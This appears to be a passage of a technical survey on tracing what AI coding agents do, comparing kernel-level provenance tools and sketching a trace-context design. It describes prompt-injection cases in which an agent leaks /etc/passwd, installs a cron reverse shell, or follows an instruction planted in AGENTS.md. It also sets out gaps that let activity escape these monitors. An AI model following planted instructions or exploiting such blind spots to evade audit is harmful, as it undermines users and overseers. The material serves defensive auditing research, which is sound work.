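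The table covers documented fields only. "Not listed" means that the maker's documentation for these records does not mention the field.

| Field | Claude Code | Codex | Copilot's kit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-call identifier | `tool_use_id` | `call_id` in telemetry, `id` in client messages | Not listed |
| Trace context given to the tool | Yes, for shell commands and HTTP MCP requests | Not listed | Yes, for the developer's own tools |
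| Number of the process started | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Start time of that process | Not listed; the execution span's start is close | Not listed | Not listed |
| Operating-system thread | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| File path | Optional, for the Read, Edit and Write tools | Yes, for edits, in client messages | Not listed |
| File identity, such as an inode number | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
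| File version | Only a commit identifier, after a successful `git commit` | Not listed; a diff for each edit | Not listed |

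## Can the link between a tool call and a process be inferred from outside the agent?

Claude Code passes the `TRACEPARENT` variable to a command only if tracing is on. An auditor who can't change an agent's settings, or doesn't trust its log, has to infer the links from what is visible outside the agent. Two recent systems attempt this. AgentSight combines several clues to infer which model reply led to which action. ExecWeave links a command to a process only when exactly one observed process fits.

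### Reading the agent's traffic

Agent frameworks change constantly, but they always need the network to reach a hosted model and the kernel to affect the machine, so AgentSight (Zheng et al., August 2025) monitors both.

Traffic to and from the model is encrypted, so AgentSight reads it just before encryption and just after decryption. Programs usually encrypt and decrypt with a library such as OpenSSL, whose `SSL_write` function takes plain text to encrypt and whose `SSL_read` function returns decrypted text. AgentSight uses eBPF to attach a probe to each function and copy the text. Many models send their replies in small pieces, which AgentSight then reassembles. A reply contains each tool request in full, so the auditor gets the command even if the framework's own export omits it, as Claude Code's does by default.

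Other probes record new processes and system calls such as `openat2`, `connect` and `execve`. A filter in the kernel discards events from all processes except the agent and its descendants. This keeps the volume of events manageable, but it excludes effects that reach an unrelated process later through a file.

Encryption probes can be difficult to place because Claude Code and Node.js programs have a copy of the encryption library built into their program files, so a probe on the system's copy captures nothing. According to Zheng and colleagues' documentation for AgentSight 1.0.29, the tool now finds the built-in copy when it starts the agent itself. To watch a Claude Code process that is already running, the user has to supply the path to its program file. AgentSight cannot trace the code editor Cursor this way, partly because Cursor's traffic isn't in the text format AgentSight expects.

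### Three clues

AgentSight connects model replies to system events using three signals:

- **Lineage:** the event came from the agent's process or a descendant.
- **Time:** the event happened shortly after a model reply, within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- **Arguments:** a command, file name or web address in the reply also appears in the system call.

Lineage alone can't separate tool calls made from one framework process. The time window helps when a tool runs as soon as the model requests it. But if the user takes ten seconds to approve a command, the window closes before the command starts. If one reply requests several slow commands and the framework runs them one at a time, the window also closes before the later ones start.

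Matching arguments is the most useful of the three for separating simultaneous calls, if the text in the reply reaches the kernel unchanged. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (Yang, Li et al., 2026) tested this by replaying recorded calls and capturing what each receiving program got, without running the commands. On Windows, Claude Code's Bash tool changed 12.0% of the 7,491 calls that contained long text, pairs of backslashes or embedded blocks of text. It changed none of the others, so the overall rate was about 2.8%. On Linux, where AgentSight's probes run, all 161,214 Codex commands in one sample reached the shell as written, but the OpenHands framework altered some commands by adding escape characters.

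The shell may still change the text before it starts a program. If the model requests `rm *.csv`, the shell replaces the pattern with actual file names, so the `rm` process's arguments include names the model never wrote. A script can also choose its files while it runs, as `tidy.py` does when it deletes `old.csv`, and only lineage can connect that deletion to T2. A matching name may also be a coincidence, because a reply that mentions `config.yaml` could match a file of that name in any folder.

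Zheng and colleagues write that the signals together "definitively establish causal relationships". This is too strong, because two identical commands that start at the same time under the same parent would match on all three. The paper also doesn't explain how AgentSight weighs conflicting signals, or what it does when two replies fit one event equally well.

AgentSight then sends the combined trace to a second language model, prompted to act as a security analyst. This model describes what seems to have happened and gives a confidence score. It can flag reading a password file as unrelated to building a program, which a fixed rule might miss. But it relies on links made in the first stage, so if those assign a deletion to the wrong agent, its explanation may repeat the mistake. The trace can also contain the hostile text that misled the first model.

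### What the AgentSight tests measured

Zheng and colleagues timed Claude Code on three tasks, running each three times with AgentSight and three times without. In *AgentLoupe*, Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) later timed AgentSight on similar tasks, with five runs each, to compare it with their own tool.

| Task | Zheng and colleagues: without and with | Added | Bao and colleagues: without and with | Added |
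|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a repository | 127.98 s, 132.33 s | 3.4% | 167.14 s, 174.70 s | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 22.54 s, 23.64 s | 4.9% | 100.40 s, 102.90 s | 2.5% |
| Compiling code | 92.40 s, 92.72 s | 0.4% | 23.00 s, 23.40 s | 1.7% |

Both sets average 2.9%. The second set supports the claim that AgentSight slows such work only slightly, but the figures for single tasks are less reliable because a model's response time and number of replies vary between runs. In Bao and colleagues' compiling test, the job appeared to run 0.1% faster with a version of their own tool than with no tool.

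To test whether AgentSight could detect an attack, Zheng and colleagues asked an agent to download and build a C project. The project's README directed the agent to a web page with a hidden prompt, which led it to run a command disguised as a build step. The command read `/etc/passwd`, a system file that lists user accounts, and sent it to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, covering the attack from the web page to the outgoing connection. The second model gave the trace a high attack score and flagged the agent's actions as inconsistent with its task.

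In another test, AgentSight detected a research agent that kept repeating a web search with the same wrong arguments. It also monitored six Claude Code sub-agents working on one repository, yielding 3,153 events after merging. The trace showed agents waiting for one another and retrying because of locked files.

These cases show that the combined trace can be useful, but the paper reports no measure of attribution accuracy. The evaluation did not check how many of the 37 merged events were attached to the right model reply, or how often the second model raises an alarm over harmless work. The attack involved a single agent, so an analyst could recognise the theft even if some events were attached to the wrong reply. The six sub-agents would have been a better test of attribution because their work overlapped, but the paper describes only the patterns observed there.

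In version 1.0.29, AgentSight now saves recordings in a database, produces audit reports on processes and file openings, and exports the model calls it captures as OpenTelemetry spans. It also runs on Windows and macOS by reading the session files that Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI save. This mode needs no eBPF, but it relies on files the agent writes itself, and the same documentation warns that logs under an agent's control may be incomplete or altered.

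AgentSight's *agent-session 0.5.8* library matches running processes to these saved sessions. The source code of an earlier version, 0.3.3, lists clues such as whether a process has the session's file open and whether it works in the same folder as the session. This helps when several agents are running, but T1, T2 and T3 all belong to one session, so matching a process to that session doesn't distinguish between them.

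(A different eBPF tool has the same name. Alibaba Cloud's *How to use AgentSight* describes it as a way to track agents' token use, model calls and process behaviour, and Alibaba Cloud includes it in a version of its Linux system for agents. None of the results above concern that tool.)

### Linking only when one process fits

ExecWeave, which Wong and Chen described in October 2026, records what the agent reports through hooks, transcripts and plug-ins in one file, and what happens on the machine in another. It does not read encrypted traffic. An optional program, the correlator, looks for links between declared commands and observed processes, and writes its results to a third file without changing the first two.

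For each declared command *s*, the correlator collects the set *K(s)* of compatible processes that it observed within a time window. The rule for making a link is:

```
link(s) = r       if K(s) = {r}
link(s) = none    otherwise
```

If the set contains exactly one process, *r*, the correlator links the command to *r*. If the set is empty or contains several processes, it makes no link.

The window opens when the agent declares the command. It closes after three seconds by default, or earlier if the tool call finishes or the agent declares another command. A process is compatible if it runs a program of the same name, or if its arguments exactly match the declaration. The correlator also abstains on commands with shell syntax, such as chains of several programs, when it can't identify a single program to look for.

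Each link has a score between 0.80 and 0.95 that reflects the kind of match. The score is not a probability. The correlator never uses it to choose between two candidates, because Wong and Chen prefer a missing link to a false one.

The correlator labels every link `inferred=true` and `causal=false`. The first label means the link came from a matching rule rather than direct observation. The second means the link is not a claim that the tool call caused the process to run. If both records contain the same identifier, ExecWeave can instead mark the match as exact, but it doesn't treat a shared identifier as proof of causation.

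ExecWeave also grades the evidence behind each finding it reports:

| Grade | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A | A system-call record that the collector marks as causal |
| B | A periodic observation of a process, also marked as causal |
| C | An event known only to have happened during the session, or one marked as non-causal |
| D | An inference, including every link that the correlator makes |
| U | Missing or unclassified evidence |

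A finding gets the grade of its weakest supporting edge. Suppose a system-call record shows process 4211 deleting `old.csv`. That edge could have grade A, but "T2 deleted `old.csv`" also depends on the inferred link from T2 to the process, so its grade can't be higher than D. The grade doesn't measure how serious the deletion is. It also doesn't establish that the record is genuine, since the system relies on each collector to label its own events correctly.

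### When the right process is missing

Wong and Chen tested the rule on artificial event sequences for which they knew the correct answers. When several compatible processes were visible, the correlator abstained as intended. A variant that had to choose the candidate nearest in time made false links.

Wong and Chen then removed the correct process from the record and left one compatible process that had nothing to do with the command. The correlator linked the command to this wrong process because the record again contained exactly one compatible process. They call this false uniqueness. Abstaining protects against ambiguity only if the collector has recorded enough to show that the case is ambiguous.

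The paper doesn't report how often either outcome would occur with real agents. On the same artificial cases, a much simpler rule that compared only the program's path did as well as the full correlator. The tests therefore confirm how the correlator behaves, but they don't show that its more elaborate matching improves the results.

Wong and Chen also ran ExecWeave on a real conversation between agents built with the AutoGen framework and a model on the same computer. ExecWeave connected three agents to the framework process they ran in. This confirmed that the two records could be joined in one graph, but it didn't test links from tool calls to the processes they start.

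How often false uniqueness occurs will depend partly on how many processes the collector misses. ExecWeave's standard collector polls, meaning it lists the running processes at regular intervals, so it misses any process that starts and ends between two checks. Wong and Chen measured this by starting short-lived processes at random points in the interval, 30 times for each setting. The last column below is a rough estimate, calculated as 30 times the process's lifetime divided by the polling interval, up to a maximum of 30.

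| Median lifetime of the process | Interval between checks | Seen, out of 30 | Rough estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 ms | 20 ms | 18 | 25 |
| 16 ms | 500 ms | 0 | 1 |
| 36 ms | 50 ms | 17 | 22 |
| 61 ms | 100 ms | 21 | 18 |
| 263 ms | 500 ms | 13 | 16 |
| 513 ms | 500 ms | 30 | 30 |

The results mostly follow the estimate but fall somewhat short at the shorter intervals. One likely reason is that a busy computer delays some checks, which makes the real interval longer than the requested one. Even at 20 milliseconds, the shortest interval this version allows, ExecWeave missed 12 of the 30 shortest processes. Many commands that agents run, such as listing a folder, finish about that quickly.

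The standard collector also doesn't record which process changed a file, only that the file changed. A more detailed Linux collector can attribute supported file operations to a process because it uses `strace`, which follows a program and its descendants and records their system calls. Connecting the deletion of `old.csv` to T2 would require the more detailed collector.

### What polling costs

Wong and Chen measured the polling collector's overhead using a program that wrote, read and checked files and started other processes. They compared runs that completed the same work with and without the collector.

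| Workload | Pairs of runs | Median time without collector | Median time with collector | Median increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 rounds of file work | 30 | 0.09 s | 0.47 s | 408.8% |
| 4,000 rounds | 30 | 1.29 s | 2.39 s | 85.2% |
| 20,000 rounds | 10 | 4.12 s | 6.69 s | 62.3% |

Part of the added time comes from starting and stopping the collector, which is why the shortest job has by far the largest percentage increase. But the added time grows from about 0.4 to 2.6 seconds as the job gets longer, so the collector also slows jobs while they run.

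A polling collector has to request and compare a full list of processes at every check, even if nothing has changed. Checking more often finds more short-lived processes but adds overhead. A kernel hook runs only when the chosen event occurs, so it can record a process that lasts a millisecond and adds little overhead while the machine is idle. However, its overhead rises with the number of events, and a full buffer can lose some of them. AgentSight's hooks also require Linux and administrator rights, whereas ExecWeave's polling collector can run on Windows and macOS too.

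The published percentages don't show which system has lower overhead. AgentSight's tests timed an agent that spent much of its time waiting for a model, and a collector can work during those waits without delaying the agent. ExecWeave's tests timed a program that worked without pausing, and the increase in running time includes monitoring files and saving records as well as polling. A fair comparison would run both systems on the same agent tasks, replaying recorded model replies so that their timing stayed the same.

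### Both rules on the tidied folder

For the tidied-folder example, we assume that each model reply arrives just before the tool call appears in the framework's log, and that the collectors see every process. AgentSight's paper doesn't specify an exact rule, so the AgentSight column shows the links that the tool's three signals would support.

| Call | AgentSight | ExecWeave |
|---|---|---|
| T1, edit `config.yaml` | Links the call to the file that 4100 opens | Makes no link, because T1 isn't a command |
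| T2, run `tidy.py` | Links the call to 4210 and 4211 | Abstains, because no process starts before T3 closes the window |
| T3, run `check.py` | Links the call to 4220 | Abstains, because two processes run `python3` |

T1 is a favourable case for AgentSight because the file name appears in the model's reply and process 4100 opens that file 0.02 seconds later. The write to `session.log` also falls within the time window and comes from the same process, but that file's name isn't in the reply. AgentSight could use this difference to separate the routine log entry from the edit, which neither ALchemist nor UIScope would do.

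Lineage and time match T2 and T3 to either command, but the script names distinguish them. Lineage then connects process 4211 to T2. However, AgentSight would also need to record deletions to show what happened to `old.csv`, and its paper doesn't list `unlink` among the calls it monitors.

ExecWeave would make no links here. T2 is declared at 5.00 seconds, and its window closes at 5.01, when the sub-agent declares T3. The first new process doesn't start until 5.02. T3's window stays open until its result at 5.31, but 4211 and 4220 both run `python3`, which is enough for ExecWeave to treat both as compatible, so it links neither. Requiring the arguments to match as well would have left only 4220, the correct process. If the two calls had run one after the other, ExecWeave would have linked each to the right process.

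A missed process could turn the second abstention into an error. If ExecWeave checked for processes at 4.99 and 5.24 seconds, and `check.py` exited at 5.23, ExecWeave would detect 4211 but not 4220. With only one compatible process left, it would link T3 to 4211 and wrongly attribute the `tidy.py` run to the sub-agent.

AgentSight's approach recovers more in this example than ExecWeave's, which is more cautious. A plausible link may be enough to prompt someone watching for attacks to look closer. Someone about to reverse T2 has more reason to prefer an explicit gap, because acting on a false link could undo the sub-agent's work on `labels.csv`. With ExecWeave's gap, they would at least know that they need other evidence, such as the script's contents or a backup.

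### Giving each call its own group

ExecWeave has since added a way to avoid the matching problem for shell commands. Version 1.0.2, which Wong and Chen released in November 2026, can start each command in its own cgroup, a group of processes that Linux tracks together. Processes the command starts stay in the same group. An eBPF program records the group's number with each event, and a signed log links that number to the tool call. ExecWeave could then separate T2 from T3 even if both ran `make` at the same time.

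This method no longer works entirely from outside the agent. A hook in Claude Code, or a similar addition to another agent, has to send each command through ExecWeave's launcher with the tool call's identifier. ExecWeave can't attribute a command that bypasses the hook, and it will link a command to the wrong tool call if the hook supplies the wrong identifier. T1 still has no group of its own because it runs inside process 4100. If one command starts a background service and a later command gives it work, ExecWeave normally attributes that work to the first command rather than the later one.

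## Can the kernel carry an identifier from a model request to the files it affects?

Suppose the user in the tidied-folder example later asks the agent to keep the folder tidy. The agent adds a line to the crontab, a table of scheduled jobs, so that the computer runs `tidy.py` every hour. The agent's session then ends, and an hour later `tidy.py` deletes another file.

On Linux, a background program called cron runs such jobs. It loads the crontabs into memory and checks every minute whether a job is due, according to the Linux manual page *cron(8)*. The process that deletes the file therefore descends from cron, not from process 4100. AgentSight would miss the deletion for two reasons. It follows only the agent's descendants, and it looks only for events within half a second of a model reply. `TRACEPARENT` and ExecWeave's process groups don't help either, because a process passes them only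 to its children.

The crontab file connects the agent to the deletion. A whole-system recorder such as CamFlow could show that the agent's process wrote the file and that cron read it. But Bao and colleagues point out that this record traces the deletion only to the agent's process, which may have handled many requests. Their tool, AgentLoupe, presented in October 2026, uses label propagation, in which the kernel copies an identifier from a process to what it writes, and from a file to the processes that read it. Older research systems such as HiStar and Flume also propagated labels, but applications had to declare them, whereas AgentLoupe creates them from the agent's conversation with the model.

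### From a prompt to a label

Like AgentSight, AgentLoupe reads the agent's traffic with eBPF probes on the encryption library. It has to recognise prompts inside the kernel, where an eBPF program has only 512 bytes of stack memory, so it uses a separate buffer and scans only part of each message for keywords from OpenAI's and Anthropic's formats. A partial scan is enough because these keywords appear near the start. A program outside the kernel later decompresses and reassembles the full text.

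When a process sends a new, independent prompt, the kernel assigns the next number in a sequence, the `chain_id`, to the thread that sent it and to its encrypted connection. The label then spreads as follows:

| Event | What the kernel does with the label |
|---|---|
| `fork` or `clone` | Copies it from the parent process to the child |
| `write` | Copies it from the process to the file's inode |
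| `openat` | Copies it from the inode to the process opening the file |
| `execve` | Copies it from the inode to the process running the file |
| `connect` or `sendmsg` | Stores it with the network socket |
| `recvmsg` | Copies it from the socket to the receiving process |

Every record that AgentLoupe produces includes a `chain_id`, so the program outside the kernel can group records by that number without comparing times or arguments.

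Bao and colleagues tested this on a malicious scheduled job. An attacker gets the agent to write a script, `payload.sh`, and a crontab entry that runs it every hour. The script opens a reverse shell, which connects to the attacker's computer and takes commands from it. If the prompt behind all this had the number 31, the label would travel like this:

1. The agent's thread has label 31 and passes it to the processes it starts.
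2. When they write `payload.sh` and the crontab entry, the kernel stores 31 on both files' inodes.
3. An hour later, cron opens the crontab and starts a shell, which executes `payload.sh`. The shell now has label 31.
4. The shell opens a network connection, and the kernel stores 31 with its socket.

An investigator who starts from the connection can look up chain 31 and find the prompt, even though the agent has exited. In the test, AgentLoupe recorded 165 log entries covering five model interactions, all in one chain. The connection went back to the test machine itself rather than to an outside attacker.

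### An instruction that crosses sessions

Files can also carry an attack from one agent session to another. Coding agents read standing instructions from text files. *Bad Memory* (2026) lists `CLAUDE.md` for Claude Code, `AGENTS.md` for Codex and `SOUL.md` for OpenClaw. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), if a malicious add-on writes to such a file, the agent has no way to tell that entry from one the user wrote. The security company Snyk has documented a campaign that used malicious add-ons to write to `SOUL.md`.

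Bao and colleagues had one session add an instruction to `AGENTS.md` that told the agent to respond to a normal query by running a command that printed "hacked". A later, independent session received an ordinary request and ran the command.

The second session picks up a label from `AGENTS.md`, but if it kept that label, AgentLoupe would merge two unrelated conversations into one chain. When the new user prompt arrives, the kernel therefore assigns a fresh number, say 58, and writes one record whose `related_chain_id` field points back to 31. An investigator can still trace the link between the two conversations. AgentLoupe also blocks older labels from replacing newer ones and rejects labels from other sessions, but it logs the rejected transfers so that these links remain visible.

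The link here means that the second session opened a file that chain 31 had written. Any other session that opened `AGENTS.md` would have the same link, whether or not it followed the instruction. Deciding whether the instruction led to the command requires comparing the two. AgentLoupe gives both chains to a language model for this purpose, and the model correctly reported an attack, with a stated confidence of 0.90.

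Bao and colleagues also measured how much AgentLoupe slowed Claude Code. Each time below is the mean of five runs. In the "capture only" runs, AgentLoupe recorded events without propagating labels.

| Task | Without AgentLoupe | Capture only | With labels | Total added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a repository | 167.14 s | 169.97 s | 174.65 s | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 100.40 s | 103.49 s | 108.40 s | 8.0% |
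| Compiling code | 23.00 s | 22.97 s | 24.78 s | 7.7% |

Propagation accounts for all of the slowdown in compiling, which is plausible because a compiler makes many system calls and the agent spends little of that task waiting for the model. The figures for the other two tasks are less certain because those tasks depend more on the model.

The two attack cases are demonstrations, and Bao and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't measured how often labels create false links or miss real ones. They also leave a side-by-side test against other tools for future work, so they infer from AgentSight's design that it would miss both attacks. The design makes that inference hard to dispute, at least for the scheduled job.

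### Agent-Warden's four rules

A simpler system tracks only whether an agent was involved. Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, mark the agent's process at the start and let the mark spread by four rules:

1. Process to process: a child inherits its parent's mark, and a process keeps its mark when it loads a new program.
2. Process to file: when a marked process writes to a file, the file's inode gets the mark. Renaming the file doesn't remove it.
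3. File to process: when an unmarked process reads a marked file, the process gets the mark.
4. Child to parent on exit: when a marked child process ends, its parent gets the mark.

Agent-Warden applies the rules only after an operation has succeeded, so a write that the kernel refuses leaves no mark. The fourth rule deliberately goes beyond what Agent-Warden can observe. A child process often passes results to its parent through a pipe, which Agent-Warden doesn't monitor. Without this rule, the trail could end when a short-lived child exits.

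Cui and colleagues express the updates in one formula:

```
τ(t+1) = τ(t) ∨ (τ(t) ⊗ C(t))
```

Here τ is a row of ones and zeros, with a one for each marked process or file. C is a table for a single event, with a one in the row of the source and the column of the destination. ⊗ means matrix multiplication with AND in place of multiplication and OR in place of addition, and ∨ means OR applied entry by entry.

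Take three nodes in the order agent A, file F and reader R, where R is an unrelated process. At first only the agent has a mark, so τ is (1, 0, 0). When A writes F, the table is:

```
           to A   to F   to R
from A       0      1      0
from F       0      0      0
from R       0      0      0
```

Multiplying (1, 0, 0) by this table gives (0, 1, 0), because the agent's mark passes along the edge to F. Combining that with the old state gives (1, 1, 0). When R then reads F, the table's only 1 is in row F, column R. Multiplying (1, 1, 0) by this table gives (0, 0, 1), and combining that with (1, 1, 0) gives the new state, (1, 1, 1).

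If the events happen in the other order, R reads F while F is still unmarked, so the product is (0, 0, 0) and nothing changes. A's later write marks F but not R. This is correct because R read the file before the agent wrote to it. Marks only accumulate, because the formula can change a zero to a one but can't change a one back to a zero.

In Agent-Warden, each event can change only one entry, so an eBPF program updates that entry directly instead of building these tables. It then sends the edge to a program outside the kernel, which assembles the graph.

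There are two ways to store the marks. Warden-Hash keeps process marks in a table indexed by process number. This works on older kernels, but Warden-Hash has to delete a process's entry when the process ends, or a new process that reuses the number could inherit the mark. Warden-Local attaches each mark to the kernel's own object for the process or inode, so the kernel cleans up the marks itself. eBPF Docs' *Map type BPF_MAP_TYPE_INODE_STORAGE* confirms that the kernel removes an inode's entry when it deletes the inode.

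In the main test, an agent started a script that wrote a temporary file, which `mv` then renamed. An independent monitoring script started `cat`, which read the renamed file. Agent-Warden followed the mark through the rename to `cat`, and from `cat` to the monitoring script when `cat` exited. Langfuse, a platform for tracing AI applications, recorded only events inside the instrumented agent. Cui and colleagues ran the test 30 times with each storage method on each of two machines, and Agent-Warden reconstructed the expected graph in all 120 runs.

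The rules therefore work reliably on a sequence chosen to exercise them. Every run repeated that sequence, so the results don't show how many unrelated processes the rules would mark on a busy machine.

To measure the slowdown, Cui and colleagues repeated a cycle of starting processes and reading, writing and renaming files 1,000 times, and averaged the results of 90 rounds.

| Machine | Warden-Hash | Warden-Local |
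|---|---|---|
| x86-64 desktop processor | 0.2% | 1.1% |
| ARM64 processor | 3.5% | 3.5% |

On the x86-64 machine, both figures are smaller than the variation between rounds. The test was demanding because the workload never waited for a model. However, Agent-Warden does less work than AgentLoupe, since it doesn't read network traffic.

### What the labels identify

Neither system's label identifies a single tool call. AgentLoupe's label identifies a chain, which can include several model interactions. The chain in the scheduled-job test included five. In the tidied-folder example, T1 and T2 followed from the same user prompt, so they would probably share a `chain_id`. A search from `summary.csv` would then return both calls, and someone would have to read the conversation to see that T2 was responsible.

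T3 also shares the chain unless the sub-agent's first request counts as an independent prompt, and Bao and colleagues don't explain how the kernel decides this. If it does count, and process 4100 runs both agents on one thread, the sub-agent's number could replace the main agent's before `tidy.py` starts. AgentLoupe would then attribute T2's work to the sub-agent.

Agent-Warden would use the same mark for all three calls and for any other agent it was tracking on the machine. An investigator could use its graph to get back to process 4100, but not to anything inside that process.

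*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also propagates labels, but to block or report actions that break a rule. An administrator or an agent declares a source, such as a program called `claude` or a file called `.env`, and anything the source influences gets its label. ActPlane stores a file's labels as a 64-bit number with one bit per label, so a file can have several labels and merging two sets takes a single OR operation. Sixty-four labels would be enough for a handful of declared sources, but might not be enough to give every tool call its own label, because a long coding session could easily make more than 64 calls.

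| | AgentLoupe | Agent-Warden | ActPlane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where a label starts | A prompt in decrypted traffic | The agent's process | A declared program, file or address |
| What it identifies | A chain of model interactions | That an agent was involved | The declared source |
| When a file passes it on | When a process opens or executes it | When a process reads it | When a process reads or executes it |
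| Measured slowdown | 4.5% to 8.0% | 0.2% to 3.5% | 1.9% to 8.4% |

The slowdowns come from different workloads, so they don't rank the systems.

Another problem for the tidied folder is that the most important event was a deletion. ActPlane monitors `unlink`, and one of its example rules blocks deletions in a data folder. AgentLoupe and Agent-Warden don't list `unlink` among the calls they monitor, so they could label the process running `tidy.py` correctly and still have no record that it deleted `old.csv`.

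### Labels that spread too far

Cron is a long-running process, and under AgentLoupe's published rules it would take label 31 when it opened the crontab. Every job it started afterwards would inherit the label, so the label would reach the right process but also many that had nothing to do with the agent, including backups and updates.

Agent-Warden's fourth rule could cause more trouble. If a user starts the agent from a terminal, the terminal's shell gets the mark when the agent exits, and so does every command the user later runs there. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the rule may create false links. They also note that if the original parent has already exited, the mark may pass to systemd, the program that starts most services on a Linux machine. Any service systemd then started would inherit the mark.

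When many processes read and write the same file, each can seem to depend on all the earlier ones. Security researchers call this dependence explosion. *Combating Dependence Explosion in Forensic Analysis Using Alternative Tag Propagation Semantics*, by Hossain, Sheikhi and Sekar, gives the example of `.bash_history`, which every Bash shell reads and writes. The paper tests remedies on recordings of staged attacks. With ordinary tag propagation, the graph of one attack had 59,967 nodes, far more than a person could examine.

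MORSE weakens labels as they travel through processes that seem harmless. When such a process reads suspicious data, the effect halves every quarter of a second, because an exploit usually succeeds or fails almost immediately. The effect also weakens each time the process writes to a file. This weakening made the attack graphs about 35 times smaller on average without losing any relevant nodes, and the largest shrank to 1,988.

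The same remedy would be risky for agents because, unlike an exploit, a scheduled job can sit in cron's memory for an hour before it runs. If cron's label faded within seconds, its other jobs would be free of false links, but the true link could disappear too. In Bao and colleagues' test, the agent had written `payload.sh` itself, so the script would restore the label when the shell executed it. But `tidy.py` was in the folder before the agent arrived and has no label of its own. It would still pick one up from `config.yaml`, but that label leads to the prompt behind the change to `keep_days`, not to the request that scheduled the job.

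AgentLoupe lets users set how long labels last and list what to ignore, so they face the same choice. Without measured error rates, they have little to base it on.

### Labels that disappear

A label can also be lost without anyone removing it. Agent-Warden's file marks last only as long as the kernel keeps the file's inode in memory, so a restart clears them all. Linux also discards some cached inodes when memory runs short. An administrator can prevent this, but Sysctl Explorer's *vfs_cache_pressure* warns that the machine may then run out of memory.

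The delayed read in Cui and colleagues' test came only tens of seconds after the agent's main work had finished, so it is weak evidence that a mark would last for hours on a busy machine. They suggest storing marks on disk in extended attributes, small named values that a file system keeps with each file, though this adds work. AgentLoupe keeps its labels in eBPF maps, which are also in memory, so a restart would presumably clear them too. Its log would still record that chain 31 wrote the crontab, but an investigator would have to know to look for that file. PASSv2 avoided this problem in 2009 by writing its records to disk along with the data.

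Probes on the usual read and write calls don't capture operations made through io_uring, a Linux interface in which a program puts its requests in a queue that it shares with the kernel. In one mode, a kernel thread checks the queue continuously, so the program can read and write without making a system call for each request, according to the Linux manual page *io_uring(7)*. Cui and colleagues list io_uring and memory-mapped files as gaps in Agent-Warden.

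AgentLoupe should handle memory-mapped files somewhat better, because it passes on the label when a program opens a file, and a program normally has to open a file before mapping it. But it labels a file only when a process calls `write`, so it would miss changes an agent made through a mapping. It would also have no label to pass on if the agent used a model on the same computer over an unencrypted connection, because the prompt would never reach the encryption library.

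## How could an agent framework link its own events to kernel records?

AgentLoupe and Agent-Warden can't reliably tell T1, T2 and T3 apart because the kernel has no record of where one tool call ends and the next begins. The agent framework has that information because it starts every call. It could pass an identifier for each call to the kernel's record using existing parts, namely OpenTelemetry's trace context, eBPF monitors that can read it, and file versions like PASSv2's. This design is a sketch that hasn't been deployed, so there are no measurements of the whole system.

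### What each event should contain

The framework would save one event when a tool call starts and another when it ends. The table gives the fields, with values for T2 from the tidied-folder example. The plan step, model request and prompt are additions to the example.

| Field | Value for T2 | Recorded by |
|---|---|---|
| Session | `s1` | Framework |
| Plan step | `P2`, "Tidy the folder" | Framework |
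| Model request | `M2` | Framework |
| Tool call | `T2` | Framework |
| Parent | The user's prompt, `U1` | Framework |
| Start and end | 5.00 s and 5.30 s | Framework |
| Trace context | Span `9a41c07be25d3f68` and its trace | Both |
| Process identity | Machine, boot, process 4210, started at 5.02 s | Both |
| File identity and version | Disk, inode number and version of each file touched | Kernel monitor, and the framework for its own edits |

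The main join key is the trace context, whose text is the same in the framework's events and the kernel records. Process identity is a weaker key, partly because a framework running in a container may record its command as process 17 while the kernel monitor records the same process as 4210.

Today's frameworks don't record which plan step a tool call belongs to. A framework could give each step a permanent identifier and require the model to include one in every tool request. The framework could then check that the identifier matches an existing step, but not that it's the right step.

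The kernel monitor would also have to track file versions itself, because Linux has no equivalent of PASSv2's version numbers and a file system may reuse a deleted file's inode number. It would start a new version whenever a process changes a file and a new object whenever an inode number is reused.

The framework should save the start event before it launches the tool. If the framework then crashes, an investigator will still find a record of the call, but with no recorded end.

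### Commands that run as separate processes

Passing trace context through the environment is now a standard method, described in OpenTelemetry's stable specification *Environment Variables as Context Propagation Carriers*. The parent normally copies its own environment, adds the context to the copy and starts the child with it. Each child gets a separate copy, so T2 and T3 can run at the same time with different values.

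Even if a program such as `tidy.py` ignores the variable, a kernel monitor can read it as the program starts. Tetragon, an open-source security monitor built on eBPF, has two options for this:

```
--enable-process-environment-variables=true
--filter-environment-variables=TRACEPARENT
```

The first option, which is off by default, adds environment variables to the event that Tetragon records when a process loads a program. Tetragon's *Daemon Configuration* warns that this can make events much larger, affect performance and capture passwords. The second option limits the recording to named variables, and an agent framework would need only one.

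According to Elastic's *capture environment variables*, the company's security software can also record environment variables that an administrator names. It silently ignores values longer than 1,023 characters, but a `traceparent` value has only 55.

For T2, the link would form like this:

1. The framework creates a span for T2 and saves the start event.
2. It starts the shell with T2's trace context in `TRACEPARENT`.
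3. Tetragon records that process 4210 has started, along with the variable.
4. The shell starts process 4211, which inherits the variable, and Tetragon records it again.
5. Process 4211 deletes `old.csv`, and Tetragon records the deletion under that process.
6. Someone looking up the deletion goes from process 4211 to the span, and from the span to T2.

The fifth step needs extra configuration because Tetragon's process events don't cover file operations. An administrator would have to write a tracing policy that hooks the kernel's deletion code.

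Programs can remove or change the variable. A command such as `env -i` removes it by starting a program with an empty environment. A program that reports its own spans, as some build tools do, may replace T2's span identifier with its own before starting other processes. Those processes still have the right trace identifier, but T1 and T3 share it, so it can't link the processes to T2 specifically.

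In both cases, a process belongs to the tool call of its nearest ancestor whose variable identifies a known call. Tetragon's `--enable-ancestors` option would supply the list of ancestors by adding it to the process's events.

OpenTelemetry also warns against putting sensitive information in these variables, since other programs may be able to read them, so the framework should pass only identifiers and keep commands and prompts in its own log. It should also save the span of every tool call, not just a sample as some tracing systems do.

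The method also works when a tool call starts another agent. According to Anthropic, if T2 ran Claude Code non-interactively, the inner session's spans would attach to T2, and that session's events would carry the trace and span identifiers even if trace export were not configured.

### Tools inside the framework's process

For T1, which has no process of its own, the framework has to mark when it begins and stops working on the call.

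A thread number isn't enough to identify the tool call behind a kernel record if one thread switches between calls, for example between editing `config.yaml` for the main agent and `labels.csv` for the sub-agent. Marking the start and end of each call doesn't separate these edits either, because both calls are open at once. The framework would also have to mark every switch, as a program modified by MPI does.

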